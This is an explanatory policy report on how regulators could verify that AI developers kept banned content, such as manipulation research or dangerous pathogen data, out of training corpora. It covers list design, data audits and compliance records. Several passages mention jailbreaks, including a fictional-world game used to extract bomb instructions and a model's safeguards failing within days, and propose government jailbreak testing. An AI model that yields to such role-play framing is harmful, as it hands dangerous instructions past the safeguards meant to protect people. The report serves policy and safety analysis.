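# Checking whether AI developers kept banned content out of training data: documentation, random data audits and government model testing

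## What training-data restrictions are and what a regulator must check

A training-data restriction is a legal rule that forbids AI developers from training a model on specified content. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing a very large body of text called the training corpus. Most AI regulation covers what a finished model produces or how people use it, while a training-data restriction covers the material the model learns from. Advocates have proposed such restrictions for subjects as different as dangerous pathogens and the psychology of decision-making. A restriction needs an excluded-content list, which legally specifies what developers may not use, and a regulator who can find out whether a developer complied.

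### Skladany's "datarails"

*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) makes one of the broadest proposals for restricting training data. The magazine *Noema* published the essay, by Penn State Dickinson Law professor Martin Skladany, on 20 November 2025. Skladany uses "datarails" to mean information that the law keeps out of training data, by analogy with guardrails, the safeguards that limit a model's output. The law school's notice, *Professor Martin Skladany proposes 'Datarails' as a new AI safety measure*, gives the essay's title as "The Case for AI 'Datarails'".

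Skladany wants lawmakers to bar research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training data. The behavioural topics he lists are framing effects (the way a choice is worded can change the decision), herd behaviour, loss aversion, choice overload, present bias, the endowment effect, social normalisation and anchoring. In neuroscience, the ban would cover topics ranging from how brain regions interact to how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. He fears that companies, governments or the models themselves will use this knowledge to manipulate consumers and voters, more subtly than social media feeds already do. He expects the list to grow to include, for instance, research on child development. He would allow exceptions for some medical and public health research, and for educational tools firewalled from the internet and other AI programs.

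Domestic enforcement takes up one paragraph of the essay, and Skladany offers four measures there, all of them as things a government could do:

- Developers verify that they left behavioural weaknesses out of their training data, and submit documentation of how they did so.
- Developers disclose a random sample of their training data for inspection.
- Governments try to jailbreak the models, which means finding inputs that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse, to see whether they hold any behavioural economics or neuroscience content.
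- White-hat hackers, outsiders who attack systems in order to expose their flaws, earn bounties for succeeding at the same thing.

He does not say who draws the sample, how large it should be, or how much listed content would amount to a breach. He thinks removal is fairly easy because a developer only has to remove information from a dataset it assembled itself, whereas a social media company must catch uploads from hundreds of millions of people as they arrive. The way developers assemble these datasets makes removal harder than this comparison suggests.

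### How developers build a training corpus

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection processed web data for its model Beam. Its engineers started with 245 billion web pages, some from outside suppliers and some from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They reduced each page to its text and deleted exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. Then they sorted the documents into mathematics, code, science, general English and other languages. For the technical categories they used classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories and sometimes make mistakes.

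From that point the engineers counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Excluding the other languages, the pool held 111 trillion tokens. Deleting near-duplicates cut it to 52.7 trillion, rule-based quality filters to 19.5 trillion, and further classifiers to 9.7 trillion, about 9 per cent of the starting volume. Adding source code, text from PDF files and foreign-language pages brought the final mixture to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The engineers repeated the material they valued most, so the model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in total.

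A regulator therefore has to check the filtered data, because most of the raw crawl is never used in training. The filters also favour the kind of text that an excluded-content list would name. Beam was trained on English web text 1.5 times on average, and on science and engineering text 2.1 times. A well-edited research article would probably survive such filters and might be repeated, unless the developer adds a filter for its subject. Some developers report filtering by content. Reflection says it filtered harmful content out of pretraining, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens for which the developers used a model to detect "policy-prohibited data". A subject filter adds one more pass over the data. Because no person can read 97 billion documents, a classifier has to do the filtering, and if it misjudged one document in a thousand, it would misjudge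 97 million.

Training then proceeds in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI published in full. Pretraining, the first stage and by far the largest, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources. A shorter middle stage of 100 billion tokens concentrated on code, mathematics and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training, the later work that shapes how a model behaves, used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems that earned the model a reward when it solved them correctly. Some of the example answers were synthetic and included long passages of written-out reasoning. A rule that covered only pretraining would leave the later stages unexamined, even though a few thousand well-chosen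 examples in post-training may matter more to a particular skill than the same number among trillions of tokens in pretraining.

Listed content can enter training data by several routes. Web crawls bring in summaries, lecture notes and forum discussions even when the original article is behind a paywall. Developers also buy data. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *The data licensing gold rush* reports that Reddit disclosed $203 million in data licensing contracts in 2024, including one with Google worth $60 million a year. Developers can also draw on user data, which outsiders can hardly see. Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type* reports that LinkedIn trains on members' posts, group messages and prompts to its AI. Heffernan writes for a firm that sells private AI systems and benefits from such concerns, but the example shows why comparison with the public web cannot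 establish what a corpus contains.

Text written by other models is the hardest source of banned content to police. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, point out that a developer can generate such text covertly, with no supplier for a regulator to question. They argue that a model that never acquired a dangerous capability cannot write data that would teach that capability to another model, so the main danger comes from models outside the rules. A developer's own older models, trained before a ban took effect, would pose the same problem.

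### Documents, information and ability

Suppose the list names research on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. A regulator might try to establish that the corpus contains none of the listed *documents*, such as the journal articles that report the experiments. It might try to establish that the corpus contains none of the listed *information* in any wording, which is a much larger claim because the same findings appear in textbooks, newspapers, marketing guides and the output of other models. Or it might try to establish that the finished model lacks the *ability* to explain loss aversion or use it to sway someone.

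One of these claims can be true while the next is false. A developer can delete every listed article and leave paraphrases in the data. If it deletes the paraphrases too, a model might still work out the pattern by itself from the millions of sales letters and arguments that remain, as Skladany concedes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the relationship between the contents of training data and the abilities that emerge from it as not yet fully understood. Conversely, a model's lack of knowledge about loss aversion does not prove that the articles were excluded, because its corpus may have contained too few of them to have an effect.

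A model's abilities can also change after the regulator has checked it. Developers and users can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) or connect it to a search engine that fetches the listed articles. Researchers are still studying how easily fine-tuning restores a missing ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trains protein models of several sizes on differently filtered data and measures how much computing it takes to recover the abilities lost to filtering.

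Skladany's four measures come down to three methods, since government jailbreaking and bounties both test the model. Each method bears on a different claim.

| Method | What the regulator examines | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer's records of its sources and filters | Listed documents were absent |
| Data audit | A random sample of the corpus | Listed documents were absent, and listed information too if inspectors can recognise it in other words |
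| Model testing | The finished model's answers | The model lacks the ability |

The rows are easy to confuse. Skladany mentions chatbots that gave researchers bomb-making instructions during safety tests, and he infers that the instructions were in the training data, "Assuming the AI didn’t reason these from scratch". That assumption is reasonable for a detailed recipe but much less so for a general insight into persuasion, where an accused developer would have the obvious defence that the model reasoned it out. If the law forbids the use of certain documents, a successful jailbreak gives the regulator a reason to search the corpus harder but does not by itself prove a breach.

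### Related proposals and the rules in force

Most proposals to restrict training data have concerned biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) asked the US Congress to prohibit training AI models on the most dangerous "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that could be misused to cause serious harm. For models built for a single field, it asked for restrictions on such research, including isolating the most hazardous biological information. Both measures would apply to data that could pose a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat if widely available. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a public process for deciding which data are most dangerous, offers a first taxonomy (the Biosecurity Data Levels), and supports legal restrictions that leave the vast majority of biological data easy to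 obtain. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, likewise reserves exclusion from training for its narrowest and highest-risk set of topics.

Some developers of biological models already voluntarily leave material out of their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

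Hausenloy and colleagues give more attention to how controls would work, and unlike Skladany, they extend them to the people who produce and sell data. Producers of dangerous material would plant canary tokens, unique strings of characters, in it, and developers would have to search their corpora for them. Developers and data vendors above some threshold would disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to an outside auditor, whereas Skladany asks for a sample. These developers and vendors would also have to protect their datasets against theft and tampering. Vendors would verify their customers' identities. Filtering would become mandatory only in a last phase, if necessary, using criteria that government safety agencies supply.

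The rules now in force in the United States and the European Union mostly restrict training data for reasons other than dangerous content. Castro (2026) surveyed them in March 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*. EU copyright law requires developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs by rights holders, EU privacy law requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, and the EU's AI Act forbids building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images. American law forbids developers to break through paywalls, and Illinois requires consent for collecting biometric identifiers. Disclosure laws in the EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data but don't forbid any subject. None of the rules in Castro's survey names a body of dangerous knowledge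 that developers must leave out. A Chinese national standard comes closer because it limits unlawful content in training data.

### Inputs or outputs

Castro's paper also makes the main case against restricting training data. He argues that law should address harmful outputs, and he calls attempts to dictate training data "both difficult to enforce and technologically misguided". He writes that a model learns statistical relationships across billions or trillions of internal parameters rather than storing documents in a retrievable form, and that nobody can easily isolate or remove the influence of one item after training. He adds that restrictive countries will lose AI development to permissive ones, citing 40 notable models from US organisations in 2025, 15 from China and 3 from the EU, though he allows that factors other than data access may explain the gap.

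Castro writes about personal data on the public web, and his argument is somewhat weaker when applied to dangerous knowledge. Because information is hard to remove after training, there is reason to keep it out beforehand, though a new ban could do little about existing models short of retraining them. Castro himself would make filtering out sensitive personal information before training one condition of a legal safe harbour. His point about enforcement is stronger, because a ban that no regulator can check burdens only honest developers. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a brief that Meta funded, reaches a similar position on copyright, where the law can still act on what a model generates, whatever it was trained on.

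Skladany replies that output safeguards keep breaking because programmers cannot foresee every trick. He cites a hacker who got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by proposing a game in a fictional world where its safeguards did not apply. Schneier later reported, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, that the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5, released in June 2026, from creating cyberattacks lasted only days. Skladany also argues that manipulation may be spread thinly over many harmless-looking answers, leaving no single output for a safeguard to block. However, his plan to have governments jailbreak models depends on the same weakness in safeguards, so these tests will reveal less as safeguards improve.

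The evidence on filtering partly supports both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it effective against some unwanted abilities and promising for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because it makes them more resistant to harmful tampering. The same report lists high costs, filtering errors and reduced dataset quality as drawbacks, and finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. That is a particular problem for Skladany. Methods for engineering a pandemic pathogen make up a tiny fraction of the biomedical literature, as *BioTIER* notes, and a model is unlikely to learn them from ordinary conversation. Manipulation is a behaviour that appears throughout advertising, fiction, politics and everyday talk, so a ban on the research literature would probably remove less of the ability and give inspectors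 a much vaguer line to enforce.

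## Writing the list of excluded content

The wording of an excluded-content list determines most of what a regulator can later verify. If the list names a particular file, an inspector can search the training corpus and report whether the file is there, but if it names only an idea, the inspector must first decide which texts express that idea, and the developer can dispute each decision. Even in biology, developers have little official guidance. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on biological risks from AI, finds that the United States has no government-wide framework for judging the dangers of biological training data. Some developers therefore make their best guess about what to leave out, Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*.

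### Five forms of list

A list can name each document or dataset by title, identifier or database entry. This leaves few borderline cases, and the drafters can settle most of them in advance by stating whether a preprint, a later edition or an extract counts as the same document. However, a developer that wanted to comply in form only could delete the journal version of an article and keep a lecture handout that reproduces its tables.

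Banning whole sources takes less drafting, since one entry can cover a million pages. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign, includes such a ban for copyright. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories exclude from their web crawling any site that courts or public authorities in the EU and European Economic Area recognise, at the time of crawling, as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that the code envisages official publication of the lists of sites. Courts and authorities decide the borderline cases, so a developer only has to look up the result. But the commitment covers only crawling, so a developer that buys the same pages from a data vendor, or crawls copies of them on another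 site, has arguably kept to it. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the code's third draft for narrowing its copyright duties to web scraping.

Fingerprints allow a regulator to ban files without handing them out. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Identical files give identical strings, and nobody can reconstruct a file from its string. A developer can check the whole corpus against the banned strings, rather than a sample, and there are no borderline cases because a file either matches or doesn't. However, changing one comma in a file changes its string completely, and so does ordinary processing. Reflection reduced each web page to its text before training Beam, so the fingerprint of an original page would match nothing in the final corpus. A regulator would do better to fingerprint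 the extracted text in overlapping passages of perhaps 50 words, which would catch a lightly edited copy wherever a passage was unchanged, but not a paraphrase.

Many proposals define excluded topics in words. The developer decides each borderline case when it sets up its filter, an inspector then decides it again, and a court may make the final decision. A developer can comply in form by reading the topic narrowly, for instance by deleting only documents that contain the phrase "loss aversion". American nuclear law does use a topic as a legal category. According to the Belfer Center, the law treats data on the design of atomic weapons as classified from the moment they exist, without an official's review. But that law mainly binds people who know they work with nuclear secrets, whereas an AI developer would have to apply a list to billions of pages that strangers wrote.

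Finally, the law can ban whatever a specified classifier scores above a specified threshold. Two inspectors who run the same version on the same text will get the same answer, so the people who trained the classifier and chose the threshold have in effect decided every borderline case. The ban would also cover harmless pages that the classifier flags by mistake and leave out dangerous pages that it misses. If developers may use their own classifiers, they decide for themselves what is banned. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused an existing filter to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. In the same article, the researcher Stella Biderman complains that AI companies reveal almost nothing about such filtering. A regulator could supply the classifier instead, but a developer with a copy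 could have a model reword flagged documents until they passed.

Drafters can combine these forms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, gives a good example. The researchers removed viral proteins from a public collection of 49.9 million protein sequences at several levels of strictness, and defined each level using public registers. They counted a protein as viral if the NCBI Taxonomy, a US catalogue of organisms, placed its source under entry 10239, which covers viruses. They counted it as human-infecting if a second database recorded a human host for that family of viruses. Their "pathogens of concern" were the human-infecting viruses that also appear on US government lists of dangerous agents or on the export-control list of the Australia Group, an association of governments.

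Anyone with the same editions of those registers can check whether a sequence belongs on the list. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues had to add nine entries by hand, delete one false match, and insert three hantaviruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. A regulator would need an official to make such corrections. It would also need to specify a dated edition of each register so that developers know which version they must follow.

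### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Text and laboratory measurements seldom have catalogue numbers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, therefore sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Tier | What a model could learn | Examples of data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the tiers below | The vast majority of biological data |
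| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome and protein sequences; protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that can cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Sequences with notes on their function; measurements of binding to human and animal tissue; diagnostic comparisons of variants |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist medical treatment | Sequences with notes on their function; laboratory tests of these traits; results from animal studies; transmission rates of variants |
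| BDL-4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics come to exceed known natural strains in transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion | Sequences of variants with demonstrated enhancements; laboratory tests of these traits; measurements of protein interactions |

BDL-1 data would require managed access with activity logs. BDL-2 would add accreditation of users' identity, BDL-3 would add approval of the intended use, and BDL-4 would add screening in advance. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Pannu, who helped write the framework, estimates that 1 per cent of biological data would face additional restrictions.

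Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local, subjective decisions. They criticise American research policies for relying on scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet their definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" something. They acknowledge that the tiers are preliminary and call for technical documents that specify the viral families, types of data and quantities in each one. Until those documents exist, the framework defines its topics only in words, though its examples are unusually good.

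Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. The rules would apply to all scientists, including those without government funding. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board or a group of its members would handle the more worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The proposal reflects experience with the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months over requests for human genetic data and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

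The Board would also ease the conflict between catching new threats and giving inspectors the fixed list they need to check a corpus. The Belfer Center argues that prevention measures should identify dangerous capabilities "rather than rely on static lists", because fixed lists miss new threats. A statute could define the danger by function and have an expert body translate that definition, perhaps every year, into a dated list of particular viral families and measurements.

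The framework covers only newly created data. It controls who may obtain the data but includes no audits of AI developers. Lawmakers could still build a training restriction on it by banning BDL-3 and BDL-4 data from general-purpose models. An inspector could then check the access logs of the institutions that hold the data to see which developers had obtained a listed dataset. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose watermarking data at BDL-2 and above with hidden identifiers that would help officials trace a leaked copy, although they say that keeping a watermark intact through editing remains technically difficult.

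### A list for cybersecurity

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post from about 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI risk, lists material that would help a model attack computers. Its author, who writes as ShayBenMoshe, would exclude:

- specific vulnerabilities and the code that exploits them, including every entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws;
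- general classes of vulnerability, such as heap overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory;
- exploitation techniques, and the defences that operating systems and compilers use against them;
- tools such as Metasploit, a widely used kit for testing and attacking systems.

He calls two other items more debatable: the source code of frequent targets, such as Linux's networking code, and technical details of real attacks. He thinks all of this content is easy to detect and so self-contained that a model trained without it would lose little else.

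Some items would be much easier for an inspector to check than others. Every CVE entry has a number, so a simple text search would find each mention. But those numbers also appear in update notices that only tell administrators to install a fix, so the list would have to state whether it excludes these notices. The Linux networking code is the easiest item to check because an inspector could fingerprint each file, but it is also among the items ShayBenMoshe is least sure about banning.

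A commenter objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, and that criminals would take over the machines running it. ShayBenMoshe replied that writing safe code requires different knowledge from attacking it. He argued that compilers and operating systems apply most defences without the programmer's involvement, and that a programmer doesn't need to know last year's specific flaws, which mainly help someone attack systems that nobody has updated. He agreed, however, that common vulnerabilities and ways to avoid them should probably stay in the training data, at least for models that complete code. This concession is sensible, but it makes the list much harder to check, because the inspector would have to judge a text's purpose as well as its subject. For example, a paragraph explaining heap overflows, a common vulnerability, can help both a careful programmer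 and an attacker.

### Why loss aversion is harder to list

Skladany describes what he would ban in several ways. He would exclude behavioural economics and neuroscience "research", then "information" on framing effects, then "concepts" such as loss aversion and anchoring (the influence of a first number on later estimates), and he would have developers verify that they included no "behavioral weaknesses". A regulator could turn the ban on research into a list of journals and article identifiers, but the other descriptions would extend to ordinary prose.

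By contrast, a table of the measured effects of thousands of mutations to one viral protein has a recognisable format and comes from a known laboratory, and it would not appear by accident in a novel or a sales letter. Bloomfield and colleagues would place this dataset in a high tier. According to the Belfer Center, a small number of laboratories hold most data on the sequences and functions of pathogens. An inspector can ask those laboratories for copies and search the corpus for them.

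Loss aversion appears in many kinds of text. The list should clearly include journal articles that measure it, and probably textbook chapters on it. A marketing blog may advise shopkeepers to tell customers what they stand to lose, without using the term. An advertisement may say "Don't lose your discount", and a character in a novel may refuse to sell falling shares because selling would make the loss real. The advertisement and the novel contain no research, but a model could learn the pattern from them. To exclude such texts, the developer would have to delete a large part of commercial and literary writing. Otherwise, many of the examples that worry Skladany would stay in the training data.

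A regulator can measure this vagueness before a ban takes effect by giving two inspectors the same documents and the same definition. Suppose each reads 1,000 documents and flags 20, but only 5 documents are flagged by both. The inspectors agree on 970 documents, mostly because neither flagged 965 of them, and they disagree about three-quarters of what each flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. Here p<sub>o</sub> is 0.97 and p<sub>e</sub> is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so κ is about 0.23, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No regulator should fine a developer under a definition that produces so little agreement. Definitions of anchoring and framing would probably work no better than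 one of loss aversion, since every crossed-out higher price on a price tag is an anchor and every headline frames its subject.

### How much is too much

Lawmakers must also choose between a complete ban and a permitted rate. Under a complete ban on a broad topic, almost every developer would be in breach, because every filter makes some mistakes and a corpus may start from tens of billions of documents. The regulator could then choose whom to prosecute. A permitted rate avoids this, but even a low rate can allow a lot of listed content. A rate of one document in a million would allow 97,000 listed documents among the 97 billion that Reflection had after removing exact duplicates. In the protein collection that Maiwald and colleagues used, proteins from all human-infecting virus families made up 0.11 per cent of the sequences, so a permitted rate of 0.2 per cent would have let a developer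 keep them all.

A developer can also halve a rate by doubling the amount of harmless text. Counting only distinct documents hides repetition, which matters because Reflection trained on science and engineering text 2.1 times on average. A better rule would cap the total number of listed tokens used in training, including repeats. Lawmakers could also allow no named datasets or fingerprinted files, which a computer can search for exhaustively, but permit a certain rate for topics. China's national standard uses a 5 per cent threshold for rejecting a whole source.

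### Copies, summaries and inherited models

Rewritten text gets past a narrow list, so the law has to state how far a ban extends beyond the original. In the strictest version of the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and every sequence at least 30 per cent identical to one. This raised the number of removed sequences from 434,907 to 2.36 million, or from 0.88 to 4.77 per cent of the total, and most of the additional sequences did not come from viruses. A ban on texts that resemble listed texts would probably expand in the same way. Software can score how close two passages are in meaning, even across languages, but a threshold low enough to catch a loose summary will also catch independent writing on the same subject.

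Lawmakers can regulate model-written text by its origin or its content. An origin rule would ban the output of any model that had trained on listed material. An inspector can't see that history in the text and would depend entirely on the developer's records. A content rule applies the same test to text written by a human or a model. Bloomfield and colleagues take this approach in BDL-1, which covers protein structures whether a laboratory measured them or a model predicted them. The Belfer Center likewise wants federal standards for biological data to cover synthetic datasets.

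Many companies start with another developer's open-weight model and train it further. Such a company could submit training data free of banned content even though its model had already learned that content from the first developer's data. The law could hold the company responsible for all the data used to train its model, including earlier developers' data that it may be unable to access. Alternatively, the law could allow companies to build only on models that have already passed an inspection. This is easier to check but would rule out most existing open-weight models, at least at first. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, needs its own clause because the second developer copies no parameters. New York's RAISE Act offers a precedent because, according to the Belfer Center, its definition of a frontier model includes one that a developer made by distilling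 another frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

### Exemptions for medicine and research

An exemption can apply to a dataset, a user or a finished model. Skladany would allow exemptions for medicine and education, which would make inspection harder. A developer with an exemption could lawfully keep banned files on its own computers, so finding them there would no longer prove a violation. The law would have to require developers to store these files separately and forbid them to use the exempt model to generate training data for their other models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose stricter controls for the most dangerous data. Approved scientists would bring their programs to a secure computing facility, which would not let them take away the parameters of models trained on that data.

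Emergencies call for faster exemptions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, points out that this exemption would be hardest to apply when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories were studying how it binds to human cells, work that produces the sort of data BDL-3 or BDL-4 might restrict. Vaccine makers chose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, so a panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by making the exemption automatic once a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of cases,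 and letting the panel reimpose controls later.

### Keeping the list from becoming a guide

A precise list of the most dangerous datasets would show an attacker what to look for. RAND, a research organisation, uses the term "biosecurity information hazards" for scientifically valuable findings that people could misuse to cause significant harm. A catalogue of such findings may itself be an information hazard. Skladany's list does not have this problem, because naming loss aversion reveals nothing useful to an attacker. The problem is greatest for narrow technical lists, which are also the lists an inspector can check best.

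Maiwald and colleagues published their rules for selecting viral proteins but did not release the filtered or withheld data. The sequences come from public sources, so a competent reader could rebuild the collection, and withholding the data only adds some work for an attacker. A regulator could go further by publishing the general criteria and listing the specific entries in a sealed annex that only vetted staff at each developer may read.

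Fingerprints would let developers search for sealed entries without reading them, but anyone who obtained the fingerprints could compare them with those of millions of public documents. The matches would be the documents that the regulator considers most dangerous. The regulator can prevent outsiders from doing this by keeping the fingerprints on its own server and using a secret key to compute them. Developers would then submit their text for comparison, and the regulator would have to limit and log queries, or a dishonest employee could use the server to test documents one at a time. Even an honest developer has to learn which of its files matched in order to delete them.

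Sealing also makes errors harder to correct. Scientists can't appeal the listing of a dataset if they don't know it is listed, and developers can't show that an entry is harmless if they can't read it. The regulator could notify the creators of each listed dataset in confidence and let an independent reviewer with access to the annex hear their appeals.

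## What developers must document

Even with a clear list of banned content, a regulator still has to check what a developer did with the list. The cheapest way is to make the developer keep records and submit them as a compliance file. A good file breaks the claim "we removed the listed content" into smaller claims that an inspector can test one at a time. Assessors under China's national standard already check some records of this kind. The EU and California also require developers to describe their training data, but lawmakers wrote those rules mostly for copyright holders and consumers. The published descriptions would be of little use to an inspector.

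### A compliance file an inspector could use

| Item | What the developer records | What an inspector can test |
|---|---|---|
| Source inventory | Every dataset used at any stage of training, with its origin, size, and dates of collection and first use | Whether the developer's storage holds datasets that are missing from the inventory |
| Filters | A saved copy of each filter, its threshold, and the dated edition of the excluded-content list that it applied | Whether the same filter makes the same decisions when the inspector runs it again |
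| Counts | Documents and tokens entering and leaving each stage | Whether the totals agree from one stage to the next |
| Filter errors | The share of listed documents missed and of harmless documents removed, with the labelled documents behind both figures | Whether the filter does as well on documents that the inspector chooses |
| Supplier warranties | Each vendor's signed statement of what it delivered and how it applied the list | Whether the vendor's own records match |
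| Post-training and model-written data | Example answers, practice problems and generated text, with the models and prompts that produced them | Whether the filters covered this data too |
| Signed statement | A named officer's declaration that the file is complete and accurate | Who answers for an error |
| Retention | What the developer keeps, where, and until when | Whether an inspector can repeat the other checks years later |

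Developers must document the filter's deletion threshold as well as the filter itself. If a classifier scores documents from 0 to 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 may retain most of the documents that would have been deleted at 0.5, yet a developer could truthfully say "we filtered our data with a biosecurity classifier" in both cases.

An inspector can easily check a developer's count of the documents a filter removed. Suppose a developer records that its filter removed 59 million of 10 billion documents, or 0.59 per cent. The inspector can draw 100,000 random documents from the saved input and run the saved filter on them. It should remove about 590, and chance alone would rarely push the number below 540 or above 640. If it removes 300, the developer used a different filter, threshold or set of documents from the one it documented.

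The inspector can also use the number of documents removed and the filter's recorded error rates to estimate how many listed documents got through. Let s be the share of listed documents that the filter catches, f the share of harmless documents that it removes by mistake, and p the share of all documents that were listed before filtering. The share of all documents removed is r = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (r − f) / (s − f). If the developer reports that its filter catches 90 per cent of listed documents and wrongly removes 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, p is about 0.1 per cent. In that case, the corpus started with about 10 million listed documents, and about 1 million got through.

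That estimate is sensitive to the filter's error rates. It would fall by more than half if the filter really removed 0.55 per cent of harmless documents, so the inspector needs the labelled documents as well as the reported rates. Those documents should come from the developer's own corpus, because a filter that does well on journal abstracts may miss the same findings in a forum post. The inspector can detect some misreporting without reading any documents. For example, if a developer says it removed 0.3 per cent of all documents and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, at least one figure is wrong, unless its filter catches listed documents less often than harmless ones.

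A supplier warranty is weak evidence by itself, since the vendor wants the sale. It is useful mainly because it leads the inspector to the vendor's records, which the developer doesn't control. If the vendor billed for 40 million documents and the inventory shows 30 million, someone has to account for the other 10 million. The contract should therefore give the regulator access to the vendor's delivery records, particularly where the vendor is abroad.

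Developers can document post-training data much more closely than a web crawl because there is less of it. For model-written text, the file should identify the exact version of the model that wrote it and show whether that model was trained on listed content, since an older model could reproduce content that the developer had deleted.

The officer's statement should make claims specific enough to be proved false, such as "we ran filter version 3.2 at a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset in the inventory", because a claim that the company took reasonable steps is hard to disprove. Under American securities law, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its periodic financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. An officer who faces that penalty has a strong reason to make the engineers put their own work in writing first.

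Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to keeping their model documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. A training restriction would require developers to keep the data as well, and storage would not be a major obstacle. At about four bytes per token, the 13.7 trillion distinct tokens in the final mixture for Reflection's model Beam would take up about 55 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The discarded material is larger. It is also more awkward to keep, because a developer that retained everything it removed would have a ready-made collection of listed content. The developer could instead keep an encrypted random sample of the removed documents and fingerprints of the rest.

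### The EU's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, using the European Commission's template. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

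The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the form covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. But the Commission limited the detail it requires to protect trade secrets. Developers choose among three very broad ranges for the amount of text and need not give the proportions of the data mixture. They have to name a private dataset from a third party only if the public already knows about it. They must also describe the websites they scraped, and a footnote to the notice specifies the domain names in the top 10 per cent by volume of content. However, the main text describes this list as being "in a summarised narrative form", which a reluctant developer could use to justify disclosing less.

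One field of the Commission's template covers the removal of illegal content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a law firm's guide, describes the required answer as a narrative account of the developer's measures. Research on loss aversion is legal, as is most virology, so the field would matter to a training restriction only if lawmakers first made it unlawful to train on the listed material. Even then, under the Commission's notice, the AI Office, which is the Commission's enforcement body for these models, may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly but will not check whether the developer trained on any specific content, which it would have to do to enforce a ban.

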